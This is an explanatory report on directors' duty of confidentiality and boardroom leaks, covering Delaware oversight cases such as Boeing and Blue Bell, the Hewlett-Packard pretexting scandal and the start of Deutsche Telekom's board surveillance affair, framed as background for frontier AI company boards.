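# Boardroom leaks: how companies handle directors' breaches of confidence, and what this means for frontier AI boards

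## What boards are told and what directors must keep secret

A board of directors has final responsibility for a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and supervise the executives running the company from day to day. The directors make the biggest decisions themselves, such as whether to sell the business. For this work they receive information the company keeps from nearly everyone else, including unpublished results, acquisition plans, legal threats and product faults. A boardroom leak occurs when a director, or someone else with access to the board's papers, passes that information to a person who has no right to it.

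Ordinary companies have long faced this problem, and it now also matters for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their directors cannot judge whether a new model is fit for release without safety and capability information: evaluation results, incident reports, an account of the safeguards and their weaknesses, and plans for unreleased models. Competitors would also value much of this information. What directors can see and must keep secret depends first on the law that already applies to any board. The US state of Delaware has the most developed law on the subject. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a reference note for lawyers, reports that a majority of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there.

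### Who sits on a board and what they read

The chief executive usually sits on the board and sometimes chairs it. Most of the other directors at a listed US company are independent, meaning they are not executives and have no significant tie to the company or its management.

A nominee director is put on the board by a particular investor or other sponsor. Katz and McIntosh (2014), in *Corporate Governance Update*, call such people "constituent directors" and say that colleagues tend to expect them, rightly or wrongly, to report back to their sponsors. Both write for Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York law firm that often defends boards against activist investors, and their wariness of these directors fits that work. A nominee director legally owes the same duties to the company and all its shareholders as any other director. A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers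 but has no vote and usually none of a director's duties. Investors in private companies often bargain for an observer's seat. An observer's obligation of confidentiality then rests mainly on a contract, which the company may not have asked for.

Boards divide their work among committees. Delaware law lets a board give a committee almost any of its powers, with exceptions such as changing the by-laws, according to Practical Law. A listed company normally has separate committees for audit, executive pay and choosing new directors, and some add one for technology or safety. Committee members get the detailed papers and question the managers concerned, while the full board gets a summary. This helps secrecy a little, because fewer people hold the most sensitive documents.

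But a board cannot use committees to withhold information from a director indefinitely. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the rest of the board had kept information from a nominee director. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, described a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered in nature". The exceptions that Katz and McIntosh take from his opinion concern legal advice, such as advice to a special committee from its own lawyers.

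The company secretary or the general counsel sends directors their papers in a board pack some days before the meeting, usually through a password-protected website. A typical pack contains the agenda, the minutes of the last meeting, a report from the chief executive, financial results and forecasts, committee reports, a list of the main risks, an update on lawsuits, and a paper on each decision the board has to make. It can run to hundreds of pages. The minutes, which the secretary writes up afterwards, are much shorter. They record who attended, which subjects came up and what the board resolved, and they seldom attribute remarks to individuals. A stolen pack would reveal the company's plans, but either document would reveal little about which directors have doubts about the chief executive. Someone who was in the room would be a better source for that.

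### The duty to be informed

Directors depend on executives for most of what they know about the company. If the executives alone decide what the board hears, the board cannot supervise them. Delaware judges have therefore developed a legal duty, starting with *Caremark* (1996), in which Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try to ensure that they learn of problems in the company.

Shareholders enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) requires them to show that the directors either "utterly failed" to put any reporting system in place, or had one and consciously ignored the problems it brought up. Carelessness is not enough, because the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. That knowledge makes the failure a breach of the duty of loyalty, a director's legal duty to put the company's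 interests before his or her own. Allen thought this was perhaps the hardest kind of claim to win in company law, and judges have dismissed many such suits at an early stage.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier for shareholder suits against directors to survive the early stage. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream, and the bacterium Listeria got into its products. The CDC, the US public health agency, counted ten patients who fell ill between January 2010 and January 2015 (*Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Blue Bell Creameries Products (Final Update)*). All ten went to hospital and three died. Blue Bell recalled all its products. A shareholder sued the directors and lost, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit in June 2019 (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*).

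The judges focused on what information had reached the board. Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, as the law firm Willkie (2019) points out. Zurn lists the other failings. Managers had no standing duty to report food safety risks to the directors, and the directors had no fixed schedule for discussing them. In the period before the deaths, managers received reports containing warnings, but the minutes contain no sign that the directors saw them. The directors did hear some favourable news about food safety, but not the unfavourable reports. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's conclusion that a board which makes "no efforts" to inform itself about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business has not acted in good faith.

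The shareholder had won only the right to continue the case. The Court of Chancery scheduled a five-day trial to start on 24 February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) described it as the first trial to test the limits of oversight claims.

The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed everyone aboard. In each crash, flight software known as MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down. The shareholders alleged that the directors had no regular means of learning about aircraft safety, and Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, had to take their well-pleaded allegations as true at that stage. None of the board's five committees had aircraft safety in its charter, and the audit committee's work on risk was chiefly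 about financial risk. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no reporting line to the directors. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent the board a monthly business summary and a dashboard on competitors, neither of which included safety data. Three people who were present when the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 recalled that no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety.

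Boeing's managers knew much more than the board did. An internal analysis had concluded that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to identify it and respond. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, estimated that without a software fix the existing fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own assessment matched this. Nobody briefed the board on these findings. Muilenburg first wrote to the directors a week after the crash. In half a page, he told them that the company believed the fleet was safe, and he did not mention MCAS. On 12 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system. The next day a director, Arthur Collins, sent Muilenburg a summary of the news coverage and said he was sure that a briefing would follow. Muilenburg then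 told the board that the article was false.

Zurn allowed the suit against the directors to proceed. The shareholders' first claim was that the lack of board-level safety reporting was itself a breach. Neither the regulator's certification of the aircraft nor the word "safety" in management's slides defeated this claim. Zurn held that when a risk is critical to the whole business, reports that managers send when they see fit are not enough. She also allowed a second claim, that the directors had ignored the first crash as a warning. As evidence that they knew better, she cited their emails. In March 2019, Collins had written to a fellow director that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device maker where both had served, began with product quality and safety. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to a note on JD Supra, a legal commentary website.

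Neither ruling specifies how much detail directors need. Zurn wrote that the failings in *Marchand* are not a checklist and that directors have wide discretion to design a system that suits their company. A regular summary without the technical details would probably satisfy the duty in many cases. But it is hard to see how a safety report to Boeing's board could have been useful without the ten-second figure, which is the kind of fact that Boeing's managers would have hated to see reach the press or Airbus.

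The duty also leads boards to create more records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute allows shareholders to demand company records, and the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing case that directors should document their oversight with such demands in mind. Delaware narrowed the section in 2025, but shareholders can still obtain minutes and many board papers. A board that takes safety seriously will therefore hold more sensitive documents than one that does not.

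### The duty to keep quiet

In Delaware, the duty of loyalty that requires directors to seek out such facts also includes a duty of confidentiality, which is the duty not to disclose or misuse company information. Lawyers generally accept this, but Delaware law has not clearly settled the duty's exact scope, or even what counts as confidential information, according to a practitioners' note on JD Supra.

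The corporation statute does not spell out a director's duty to keep corporate information confidential, and few cases address it. Katz and McIntosh quote the lawyer Cyril Moscow, who in 2011 found "little case authority" directly on the duty. One likely reason is that suing a director over a leak makes the dispute public, and perhaps the secret too. The law is least certain for nominee directors, who may share some information with their sponsors within limits that the courts have only partly defined. Many companies write their own confidentiality policies because the law gives little guidance.

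German law is much more definite. A German stock corporation has two boards, a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that oversees it. The Stock Corporation Act (*Aktiengesetz*) forbids members of both to disclose confidential information and company secrets that they learn through their office. Section 116 expressly requires supervisory board members to keep confidential reports and deliberations secret. Section 404 makes it a crime to disclose a company secret without authority. At a listed company, the maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the offender acted for payment, for enrichment or to cause harm.

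Prosecutors can enforce the criminal provision only if the company asks them to, and it covers only secrets, not all confidential information. A supervisory board member who repeats a colleague's confidential remark to a reporter breaches section 116 but does not necessarily commit a crime. Still, German law sets out directors' duty of confidentiality in a statute, while directors in Delaware have to work theirs out from general principles.

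In the United Kingdom, directors' obligation to keep board matters confidential comes from the judge-made law of confidence and from their general duties under the Companies Act 2006, which has no section specifically on boardroom confidentiality. One of those duties, to avoid conflicts of interest, covers exploiting company information and continues after a director leaves. Leaking board secrets is not generally a crime, though disclosing price-sensitive information can be an offence under insider-dealing law.

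### Market secrets and boardroom talk

Much of the law people associate with corporate secrets protects investors, and it covers only part of what a director knows. Material non-public information is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to trade, such as a planned merger or a bad quarter. Board deliberations are what directors say, ask and think in a meeting. A director learns from them how colleagues rate the chief executive, which of them opposed an acquisition, and what they think of one another.

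Much of this information would never move the share price, but Katz and McIntosh argue that disclosing it can do serious damage because directors who fear exposure stop speaking freely and the board can no longer make decisions in time. They argue from professional experience and offer no measurements, but their explanation is plausible.

In 2000 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") to stop public companies from tipping off favoured investors. The rule covers only material non-public information. If a company, or a director or senior official acting for it, gives such information to a broker, an analyst, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must also make it public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was unintentional. The company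 may still share the information privately with someone who has expressly agreed to keep it confidential.

Regulation FD does little to prevent boardroom leaks. A dispute between two directors falls outside it unless the dispute is material to investors, and reporters are not among the recipients the rule lists. A director who leaks in breach of a duty to the company does not count as acting for the company, so the company has not broken the rule. The rule also generally does not apply to companies with no publicly traded securities. Insider-trading law reaches further, since it can punish a director who tips off a trader, but it too applies only to material information. Both may therefore fail to cover technical facts, such as a weakness in a product's safeguards that might matter little to an investor but a great deal to a rival. The company then has to rely on trade secret law and the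 director's general duty of confidentiality.

A leak at the US retailer J.C. Penney shows how the same document can contain both kinds of information. William Ackman sat on its board, and his hedge fund owned nearly 18 per cent of the shares. In August 2013 he gave a news outlet two letters he had written to the other directors, in which he described boardroom discussions and complained about the search for a new chief executive. He resigned from the board in the aftermath. Investors in a struggling retailer may well care who will run it, but they may not care how the directors argued over the search, so a rule that covered only material information would leave room to dispute whether it applied to the letters.

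Judges can treat deliberations themselves as confidential. Katz and McIntosh describe a 2005 case about the Walt Disney Company in which a Delaware judge kept documents about directors' private communications and deliberations confidential. He gave "significant weight" to the company's written confidentiality policy.

### How information leaves a board

Some of the routes out of a boardroom need a disloyal or careless director, and others need no director at all.

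- To a reporter: a director who has lost an argument in the room, or wants to win one, takes it to the press, openly as Ackman did or anonymously.
- To a trader: a director passes on news, and someone buys or sells shares before the public hears it.
- To a sponsoring investor: a nominee director briefs the fund behind the nomination, which Katz and McIntosh think is probably more common than leaking to the press.
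- To a rival: a director with a job, an investment or a friendship at a competitor carries plans across, on purpose or by accident.
- Through court process: shareholders or opponents in a lawsuit obtain the board's records and a judge quotes them, which is how Collins's emails became public.
- By theft: an intruder breaks into the board's website or a director's email account, or somebody walks off with the papers.

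## Hewlett-Packard, 2005 to 2007: the leaks, the investigation and its consequences

A director of Hewlett-Packard (HP), the Californian computer company, talked to reporters. While trying to identify him, HP's investigators obtained the private telephone records of directors, journalists and members of their families. HP's chairman and general counsel left over the investigation, and California prosecuted the chairman and four other people.

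Much of the evidence is public because Congress questioned some of the participants under oath. *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a hearing on 28 September 2006, contains testimony from the former chairman, the company's outside lawyer and one of its security investigators, along with extracts from internal emails and notes. Ten other witnesses, including the general counsel and several private investigators, used their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves and refused to answer questions. Those who testified had reasons to defend themselves, and their accounts contradict one another or the documents on some important points.

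### The leaks of 2005 and the first search

In January 2005 Carly Fiorina, then chairman and chief executive, and the board's nominating and governance committee believed someone was leaking from the boardroom. They asked for help from Larry Sonsini, whose law firm, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, was one of several that advised HP. Sonsini spoke to each director, reminded them of their duty of confidentiality and reviewed how the board was working. Nobody confessed, and George Keyworth, a long-standing director, denied being the source. Sonsini later told Congress he saw the leaks as a symptom of a bigger problem on the board.

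Patricia Dunn, a director since 1998, became chairman after Fiorina left in February 2005. As non-executive chairman, she chaired the board's meetings but did not manage the company, had no staff or office, and had no authority over the chief executive. According to Dunn, seven of nine directors told her in separate conversations that dealing with the leaks should be her top priority after finding a new chief executive. Keyworth was not one of the seven. The board never voted to hold an investigation, so no resolution set out who would supervise it or which methods were off limits.

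Dunn took the problem to Bob Wayman, the chief financial officer and acting chief executive. He referred her to Kevin Huska, the head of global security, who referred her to Ronald DeLia, a private investigator. DeLia's company, Security Outsourcing Solutions, had done this kind of work almost exclusively for HP for eight or nine years. Dunn told Congress that she neither hired nor supervised DeLia, but on 19 April 2005 she emailed him the phone numbers of everyone who had attended a meeting described in a press article. She also chose the codename, Project Kona, after the place in Hawaii where she was on holiday when they first spoke.

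DeLia used pretexting, which means obtaining someone's personal records by impersonation or deceit. He wanted lists of telephone calls, which show whom a person called, when and for how long, but not what was said. An investigator can search them for calls between directors and reporters. Ann Baskins, HP's general counsel, made handwritten notes on 15 June 2005 that mention using a pretext to get information from phone companies. On 6 July DeLia's company ordered the records of Robert Knowling, one of the directors. That month DeLia emailed Dunn a report describing the work on phone records and on the backgrounds of *BusinessWeek* reporters and HP directors. The investigation ended in August without finding the source.

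### January 2006 and the second search

On 23 January 2006 the technology news site CNET published an article about HP's long-term strategy, in which an anonymous source described a private planning meeting. Dunn testified that leaks that month also involved CSC, a listed technology services firm, and might have moved its share price by as much as 8 per cent. If so, somebody might have broken securities law. This possible effect on CSC's share price was the most specific harm that anyone at the hearing attributed to the leaks, but share prices move for many reasons.

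Dunn and Mark Hurd, who had become chief executive in April 2005, agreed to start a new investigation. Dunn recommended an outside investigations firm such as Kroll. Baskins felt strongly that Kevin Hunsaker should run it instead. Hunsaker was a senior lawyer who reported to her and was responsible for business ethics at HP. Joe Barton, the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, understood that HP put a lawyer in charge so that attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice secret, would protect the investigation.

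Hunsaker kept DeLia on. He also used Anthony Gentilucci, who managed HP's investigations worldwide, and two of HP's security investigators, Fred Adler and Vincent Nye. DeLia bought phone records from Action Research Group, a company owned by Joseph DePante, which bought them from subcontractors. Two outside firms therefore stood between HP's legal department and the people who obtained the records, which made it easier for everyone at HP to say they had not known exactly how those people did it.

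No one at HP accepted that the final decisions had been theirs. Dunn said that Hunsaker chose the methods and Baskins oversaw him. Baskins reported to Hurd, who told Congress that a proper inquiry had become "a rogue investigation". Dunn received progress reports and attended about three briefings over thirteen months. At each regular board meeting during the first investigation, she told the other directors that an inquiry was under way but did not describe it, because the investigators had advised her that suspects who know the methods can defeat them.

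That advice was sensible, but it stopped the board from supervising executives as it normally would, because every director, including Dunn, was a suspect. No director outside the inquiry knew enough about it to object, and the board had not asked anyone independent to oversee it.

By Hurd's count, the investigators targeted nine journalists, two HP employees and seven current or former directors, as well as members of some of their families. Adler testified that the investigators had looked into the entire board, which Dunn said she had not known. She had learned only a few weeks earlier that they had obtained her own phone records. In February 2006 a subcontractor named Bryan Wagner sent Action Research the records for the Keyworths' home telephone, their fax line and the personal phone of Keyworth's wife, Marian. Another subcontractor supplied records of CNET reporter Dawn Kawamoto's January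 calls.

Some of HP's investigators objected. On 28 January 2006 Hunsaker asked Adler whether HP could lawfully get the text messages of Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board. Adler replied within minutes that HP could not legally obtain such records unless it paid the bill or had consent. Two days later Hunsaker asked Gentilucci about DeLia's methods. Gentilucci told him that investigators used a ruse on the phone companies' operators, which he described as "on the edge, but above board", and Hunsaker wrote back, "I shouldn't have asked."

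On 7 February Nye wrote to his superior, Gentilucci, that the practice was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal" and could damage HP's reputation. Nye asked the team to stop immediately and to disregard what it had already gathered. Adler complained to his own manager, Timothy O'Neill, a former police officer, who took the complaint to Gentilucci and Hunsaker. Gentilucci and Hunsaker continued the work, and the objectors were assured that at least two lawyers, including Hunsaker himself, had approved it.

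Adler told Congress that he and Nye did not go higher because they thought Hurd, Dunn or Baskins would have referred them back to Hunsaker. Dunn testified that she heard of Adler's objection less than a week before the hearing, and of Nye's only that morning, when her lawyer read about it in a newspaper. If she is right, it took about seven months for her to hear the objections of the two people best qualified to warn her.

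### Surveillance and an invented source

The investigators went beyond phone records. On 2 February 2006 they gave Dunn a slide presentation, with Baskins present. The slides listed surveillance of Keyworth at a speech in Colorado two days earlier, preparations for searching people's rubbish, and a feasibility study for placing undercover clerical workers in the San Francisco offices of CNET and *The Wall Street Journal*. No witness said that HP had carried out the newsroom plan. Representative Jan Schakowsky said that investigators had also photographed Keyworth's home in Italy and watched his wife at a restaurant.

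Dunn did not remember seeing the slides about methods. She said she had concentrated on the pages about who the leaker might be, and that she learned of the surveillance of the Keyworths from press reports the following September.

Dunn did know about an email to Kawamoto. The investigators invented an HP insider, "Jacob", to correspond with Kawamoto, and Hunsaker wrote a message in which Jacob offered her company news. They hoped she would forward it to Keyworth. An attachment contained a tracer, software that would tell the investigators when somebody opened the document and roughly where that person was. Adler, who proposed the tracer, said that at best it would have pointed to an internet customer somewhere in northern California. So even a successful trace could not by itself have proved who the source was. Dunn heard afterwards that the attempt had failed.

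Hunsaker sent Dunn the draft on 22 February. She replied that it was "very clever" and that anything that might leave HP also needed Hurd's approval. The next day Hunsaker told her that Hurd was happy with the concept and the content. In prepared testimony, which a committee member read out, Hurd confirmed that he had approved the content but said he did not recall seeing or approving the tracer. Dunn told Congress that she regretted the word "clever" and had never thought it was her role to approve methods.

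HP's policy still permitted tracers at the time of the hearing. Adler estimated the company had used them one or two dozen times, mostly in cases such as theft. Dunn thought investigative methods like HP's might be common at large companies. Sonsini said he had not seen such an investigation of a board's leaks in forty years of practice. But Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, was also searching call records for a boardroom leaker at about this time.

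### The legal advice

HP's executives and lawyers asked several times whether the methods were legal. Each time, the person who answered was either running the investigation or relying on the people who were.

The committee's staff found only one legal opinion, by John Kiernan, a lawyer for DeLia's company. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Ed Whitfield, a law clerk had written it. Dunn said there was also a memo approving the methods, but HP had not produced it. She relied on Baskins, and believed that Baskins relied on Hunsaker. Hunsaker later said that Dunn and Baskins had asked him to confirm the legality of pretexting before they met Hurd in Los Angeles in March. Dunn called this "very close to true", except that she remembered asking about phone records. A footnote in Hunsaker's draft report of 10 March stated that the team had used a lawful method common among law firms.

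Sonsini first heard of the investigations in mid-March 2006 and received the draft report on about 6 April. He noticed the footnote and thought the covert work "somewhat over the top". He asked Baskins whether she had taken expert advice, and she assured him that she had. He did not inquire further, because HP had asked him to advise on what to do about the leaker, not to examine how it had found the leaker.

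Sonsini's best-known statement on the legality of the investigation came in June, a month after Perkins had resigned from the board. Perkins wrote to him that a lawyer, Viet Dinh, considered the investigation illegal. Sonsini obtained written answers from Baskins and Hunsaker, and on 28 June he told Perkins that the process appeared to have been "well done and within legal limits". He insisted to Congress that he was only passing on what HP's lawyers had told him, not giving a legal opinion, and that he had not known at the time what pretexting was. But his email used the word and called it a common investigative method. Perkins could reasonably have taken such a message from one of Silicon Valley's leading lawyers as a considered judgement.

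Nobody outside the investigation examined the law properly until August. The board engaged Wilson Sonsini, which interviewed the participants between about 9 and 23 August. The firm advised that pretexting was not generally unlawful except where it concerned financial institutions, but it could not confirm that HP's investigators had acted legally. At the hearing, Whitfield read out a section of the California Penal Code that prohibits obtaining customer records from a public utility by false pretences, and Sonsini agreed that the investigators might well have broken it. A week before Sonsini's email to Perkins, an FBI witness had told the same subcommittee that there were compelling reasons to think the practice violated federal law.

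Dunn said in her defence that her colleagues had asked for the inquiry, that she was neither a lawyer nor an investigator, and that she had relied on qualified people who repeatedly told her everything was legal and standard practice at HP. Delaware law gives this argument some support, because it protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and advisers.

How far it helps Dunn depends on what she knew. She said she knew by June 2005 that investigators were using phone records, but believed the records were publicly available. She said she did not understand until the summer of 2006 that investigators were impersonating people. DeLia told Wilson Sonsini he had no doubt that he had discussed impersonation with her in 2005. According to the firm's notes, Dunn thought somebody had probably told her about false pretences. She disputed the notes, which nobody had shown her to check, but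 Sonsini stood by them. DeLia refused to testify before Congress, so it could not question him about his claim.

Even on her own account, Dunn did not ask enough questions. Most people would be startled to learn that a stranger could find out whom they had phoned. When Representative Greg Walden pressed her on how she thought anyone could obtain such records, she said she had not thought about it. She also knew about Jacob, and could have seen without a lawyer's assurance that the email was a deception. When asked at the hearing whether she accepted personal responsibility for what had happened, she said she did not.

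### The board meeting of 18 May 2006

By April the investigators had tentatively concluded that Keyworth was the source for the CNET article. Dunn, Hurd, Baskins, Sonsini and Robert Ryan, who chaired the audit committee, agreed that Ryan should take the findings to the full board. He interviewed Keyworth on 17 May.

The board met the next day at HP's headquarters in Palo Alto, with one director absent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), an order that settled a later case about the company's disclosures, gives the fullest official account of the meeting. The order does not name Keyworth, but Dunn's testimony does. Ryan first described the findings without identifying the source, so that the directors could discuss the conduct before they knew whose it was. After Ryan named him, Keyworth explained himself to the board and left the room.

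According to Representative Tammy Baldwin, Keyworth reportedly said, "I would have told you all about this. Why didn't you just ask?" Sonsini had asked him in early 2005, and Keyworth had denied leaking. But that was a year before the CNET article, and none of the testimony describes anyone asking him directly about the article until Ryan's interview, by which time the investigators had his family's phone records. A second conversation might have failed as the first did, but it would have taken very little effort.

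Perkins objected strongly to how the board was handling the matter. He chaired the nominating and governance committee and knew in general terms about the investigation. He believed he and Dunn had agreed that, once they identified the source, they would approach the person privately, obtain a promise not to do it again and tell the other directors that the matter was closed, without naming the person. Dunn denied this. Perkins told the board that somebody should have taken the source aside, asked for an explanation and given a warning. He also argued that the offence was relatively minor and that Keyworth had contributed a great deal to HP.

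A private conversation was a good idea, and Ryan had in effect held one the day before. The real dispute was over whether the rest of the board should learn the name, and Perkins had the weaker case. Most directors had wanted to know who was leaking, and some may have been under suspicion themselves. His plan would have left two people to decide how to deal with a colleague's breach of duty, and Dunn described Perkins as Keyworth's friend and ally. But naming Keyworth in front of the whole board made it much harder to settle the matter quietly.

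After about ninety minutes of argument, the directors voted by secret written ballot to ask Keyworth to resign. Perkins repeated his objections, resigned and walked out at about 2 p.m. Keyworth refused to resign. The board could not remove him because, as Sonsini explained to Congress, only shareholders can remove a director. The leaker HP had spent more than a year looking for therefore stayed on the board and kept his access to its confidential information.

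According to Dunn, no one at the meeting criticised the investigators' methods. Perkins resigned over how she and the board handled the result, and he did not challenge the legality of the search until June. Neither Dunn's testimony nor the SEC's findings support the common belief that he quit in protest against pretexting.

### What HP told its investors

When a director leaves, a listed US company must report it to the SEC on a Form 8-K, which companies file after certain important events. The company must give a reason only if the director resigned because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices that an executive officer knew about. It must then briefly describe the disagreement, give the director a copy of the filing and a chance to respond, and publish any letter the director writes in reply.

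HP reported Perkins's resignation in a Form 8-K on 22 May 2006 but gave no reason for it, and the accompanying press release did not mention a disagreement. HP had concluded, on the advice of Baskins and outside lawyers, that Perkins's disagreement was with Dunn personally and not with the company. Sonsini testified that he had put the wording of the disclosure rule to Perkins before the filing, and that Perkins had denied having any disagreement of the kind it covered.

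The SEC rejected this reading. Perkins had objected to presenting the findings to the full board and to the majority's decision to ask for a resignation. The SEC concluded that HP should have disclosed the disagreement, because both were important matters of corporate governance and concerned HP's policies on sensitive information. HP disclosed it only on 6 September 2006, after Perkins and the SEC's staff had started to question the filing.

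On 23 May 2007 HP agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to an order not to break the reporting rules again. The order imposed no fine and did not address whether pretexting was legal. In a press release that day, the SEC's head of enforcement, Linda Chatman Thomsen, said that investors have a right to know when such a dispute causes a director to resign (SEC, 2007).

This is perhaps the most useful legal result of the affair for other boards. If a director resigns over an argument about a leak, the company may have to disclose the argument, even if it wanted to deal with the leak discreetly. It cannot avoid this by calling the argument a clash of personalities. However, the rule requires only a brief description, and the company does not have to repeat the secret that leaked.

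### Resignations, prosecutions and a new law

The search became a public scandal when HP disclosed it in the filing of 6 September 2006. Keyworth resigned on 12 September. Dunn at first had the board's support and planned to step down as chairman the following January while remaining a director. As press coverage grew worse, the board asked her to leave altogether, and she resigned on 22 September. Hurd became chairman as well as chief executive. Hunsaker and Gentilucci left in the week of the hearing, and Baskins resigned just before she was due to testify. Representative Edward Markey put Baskins's leaving package at more than $3.6 million, and Dunn said she herself received nothing.

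California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, announced a civil settlement with HP itself on 7 December 2006. The company agreed to pay $14.5 million, of which $13.5 million went into a fund to help the state's prosecutors investigate violations of privacy and intellectual property rights. Another $650,000 was a civil penalty, and $350,000 covered the cost of the state's investigation. HP also promised to strengthen its oversight of ethics and internal investigations.

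Lockyer had already filed felony charges against five people on 4 October. The charges included identity theft, conspiracy and using false pretences to obtain confidential information from a public utility. None of the five went to prison in the California case. Federal prosecutors also prosecuted three of the people who had supplied the phone records, and those cases did not end until 2012.

| Defendant | Role | California case | Federal case |
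|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia Dunn | Chairman of HP | A judge dismissed the charges in March 2007 | – |
| Kevin Hunsaker | HP lawyer who ran the 2006 investigation | The court agreed to dismiss the charges in return for 96 hours of community service | – |
| Ronald DeLia | Private investigator | Same terms as Hunsaker | – |
| Matthew DePante | Manager at Action Research | Same terms as Hunsaker | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2012; three years' probation |
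| Bryan Wagner | Subcontractor | The state dropped its charges because of the federal case | Pleaded guilty in January 2007; three months in prison, imposed in December 2012 |
| Joseph DePante | Owner of Action Research, and Matthew's father | Not charged | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2012; three years' probation |

Wagner, a subcontractor at the far end of the chain who had dealt with Action Research, was the only person sentenced to prison. The people who had wanted the information and used it suffered mainly in their careers. This was because prosecutors could show fairly easily what Wagner had done, but for people further up they had to prove what those people knew, and almost everyone at HP had an email saying the methods were legal or remembered someone saying so.

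Congress then made the law clearer. Before the scandal, in March 2006, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had unanimously approved a bill that would have allowed the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to seek civil penalties. The House was due to vote on it on 2 May, but the bill disappeared from the schedule without explanation. Several members complained about this at the hearing, where Dunn and Sonsini both said that the law needed to be clearer.

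Congress passed a different bill in December, and President George W. Bush signed it on 12 January 2007. The Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to obtain confidential phone records from a phone company by fraud. The Act exempts lawful investigations by the police and intelligence agencies. It also covers people who sell such records without authority, and those who buy or receive records that they know, or have reason to know, were obtained by fraud. A company that hired a chain of contractors today would therefore find it much harder to rely on the contractors' word that the method was legal.

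Dunn had also asked Congress to give companies an approved way of investigating serious leaks, perhaps through the SEC, but the Act did not create one. Representative Anna Eshoo, whose district included HP's headquarters, asked what a company could do about a director who would not stop talking. Sonsini answered that the company could sue if the breach had harmed it, and that otherwise it was up to the shareholders.

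### The leaks compared with the search

HP counted ten unauthorised disclosures to the press over about two years. Dunn said that seven came from Keyworth and that he later admitted it. The leaks clearly damaged trust on the board, although Dunn and Sonsini both described divisions that went well beyond them. Sonsini told Congress that leaked deliberations weaken a board, and Katz and McIntosh make a similar argument. That harm is real, although nobody at the hearing quantified it.

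There is little evidence of other harm. The possible 8 per cent movement in CSC's shares would have affected another company's investors more than HP's. In its findings, the SEC mentioned only the CNET article in connection with the director whom the investigators identified. Baldwin thought the leaked information seemed "rather benign", though confidential. When HP announced Keyworth's resignation, it accepted that he had been trying to further the company's interests by speaking to CNET, but maintained that he had not gone through the proper channels.

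The harm done by the search is much easier to document. It invaded the privacy of eighteen people, nine of them journalists who owed HP no duty, and of members of their families. HP paid $14.5 million in the California settlement alone. That was a small sum for the company, but it also lost its chairman, its general counsel and several other staff, which was a more serious loss. The search also defeated its own purpose, because Congress and the SEC published the directors' disagreements, extracts from the board's minutes and the general counsel's private notes, and the public learned far more about HP's boardroom from the investigation than it had from Keyworth.

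This comparison is somewhat unfair to Dunn, because the harm from a leak is mostly hidden, while the harm from a scandal is visible. The investigation also found a source, which Sonsini's questions had failed to do. HP's mistake was how far it went to find the leaker, not the decision to look. According to Adler, staff had agreed that the company could examine its own phone records, email accounts and computers, and Dunn had suggested an outside firm at the start. HP could have stopped there and accepted that it might never know who had talked. That would have left a leaker on the board, but the vote of 18 May did not remove him either, and he stayed for almost four more months.

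## Deutsche Telekom, 2005 to 2010: spying on a supervisory board

In 2005 the security department of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest phone company, began searching customers' call records for calls between journalists and members of the company's own supervisory board. Deutsche Telekom already held the records of millions of customers, whereas Hewlett-Packard's investigators relied on people who tricked phone companies into handing records over. The suspects included directors who represented the employees, so the affair also raises the question of how much such directors may tell those employees.

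### Employees on the board

A German supervisory board appoints and can dismiss the members of the management board, and nobody may sit on both boards. Under the Co-Determination Act of 1976, the employees of a company with more than 2,000 staff in Germany choose half of the supervisory board, and shareholders elect the other half. The chairman normally comes from the shareholders' side and has a second vote to break a tie.

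Deutsche Telekom's supervisory board had twenty members, ten representing shareholders and ten representing employees. Some of the employee representatives were trade union officials, and others were company employees who also sat on a works council, an elected body that represents staff in dealings with management. The federal government also had a representative on the board. *Spies on Staff* (2008), from the German broadcaster DW, put the government's stake in the company at one third.

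On 20 January 2005 the business magazine *Capital* published details of Deutsche Telekom's confidential medium-term plan, which until then only the two boards had known. The most reliable account of what followed is BGH (2012), a judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled on a security manager's appeal and set out the facts found at his trial.

The leaker could have been on either board. DW's *Above the Law?*, an opinion piece, described leaks as a weapon that Telekom's leading executives had used against one another for years. But DW's *Data abuse* (2010) says media reports had also revealed plans for large job cuts, which a director chosen by the staff had an obvious motive to leak. This may be why suspicion fell on the employee representatives.

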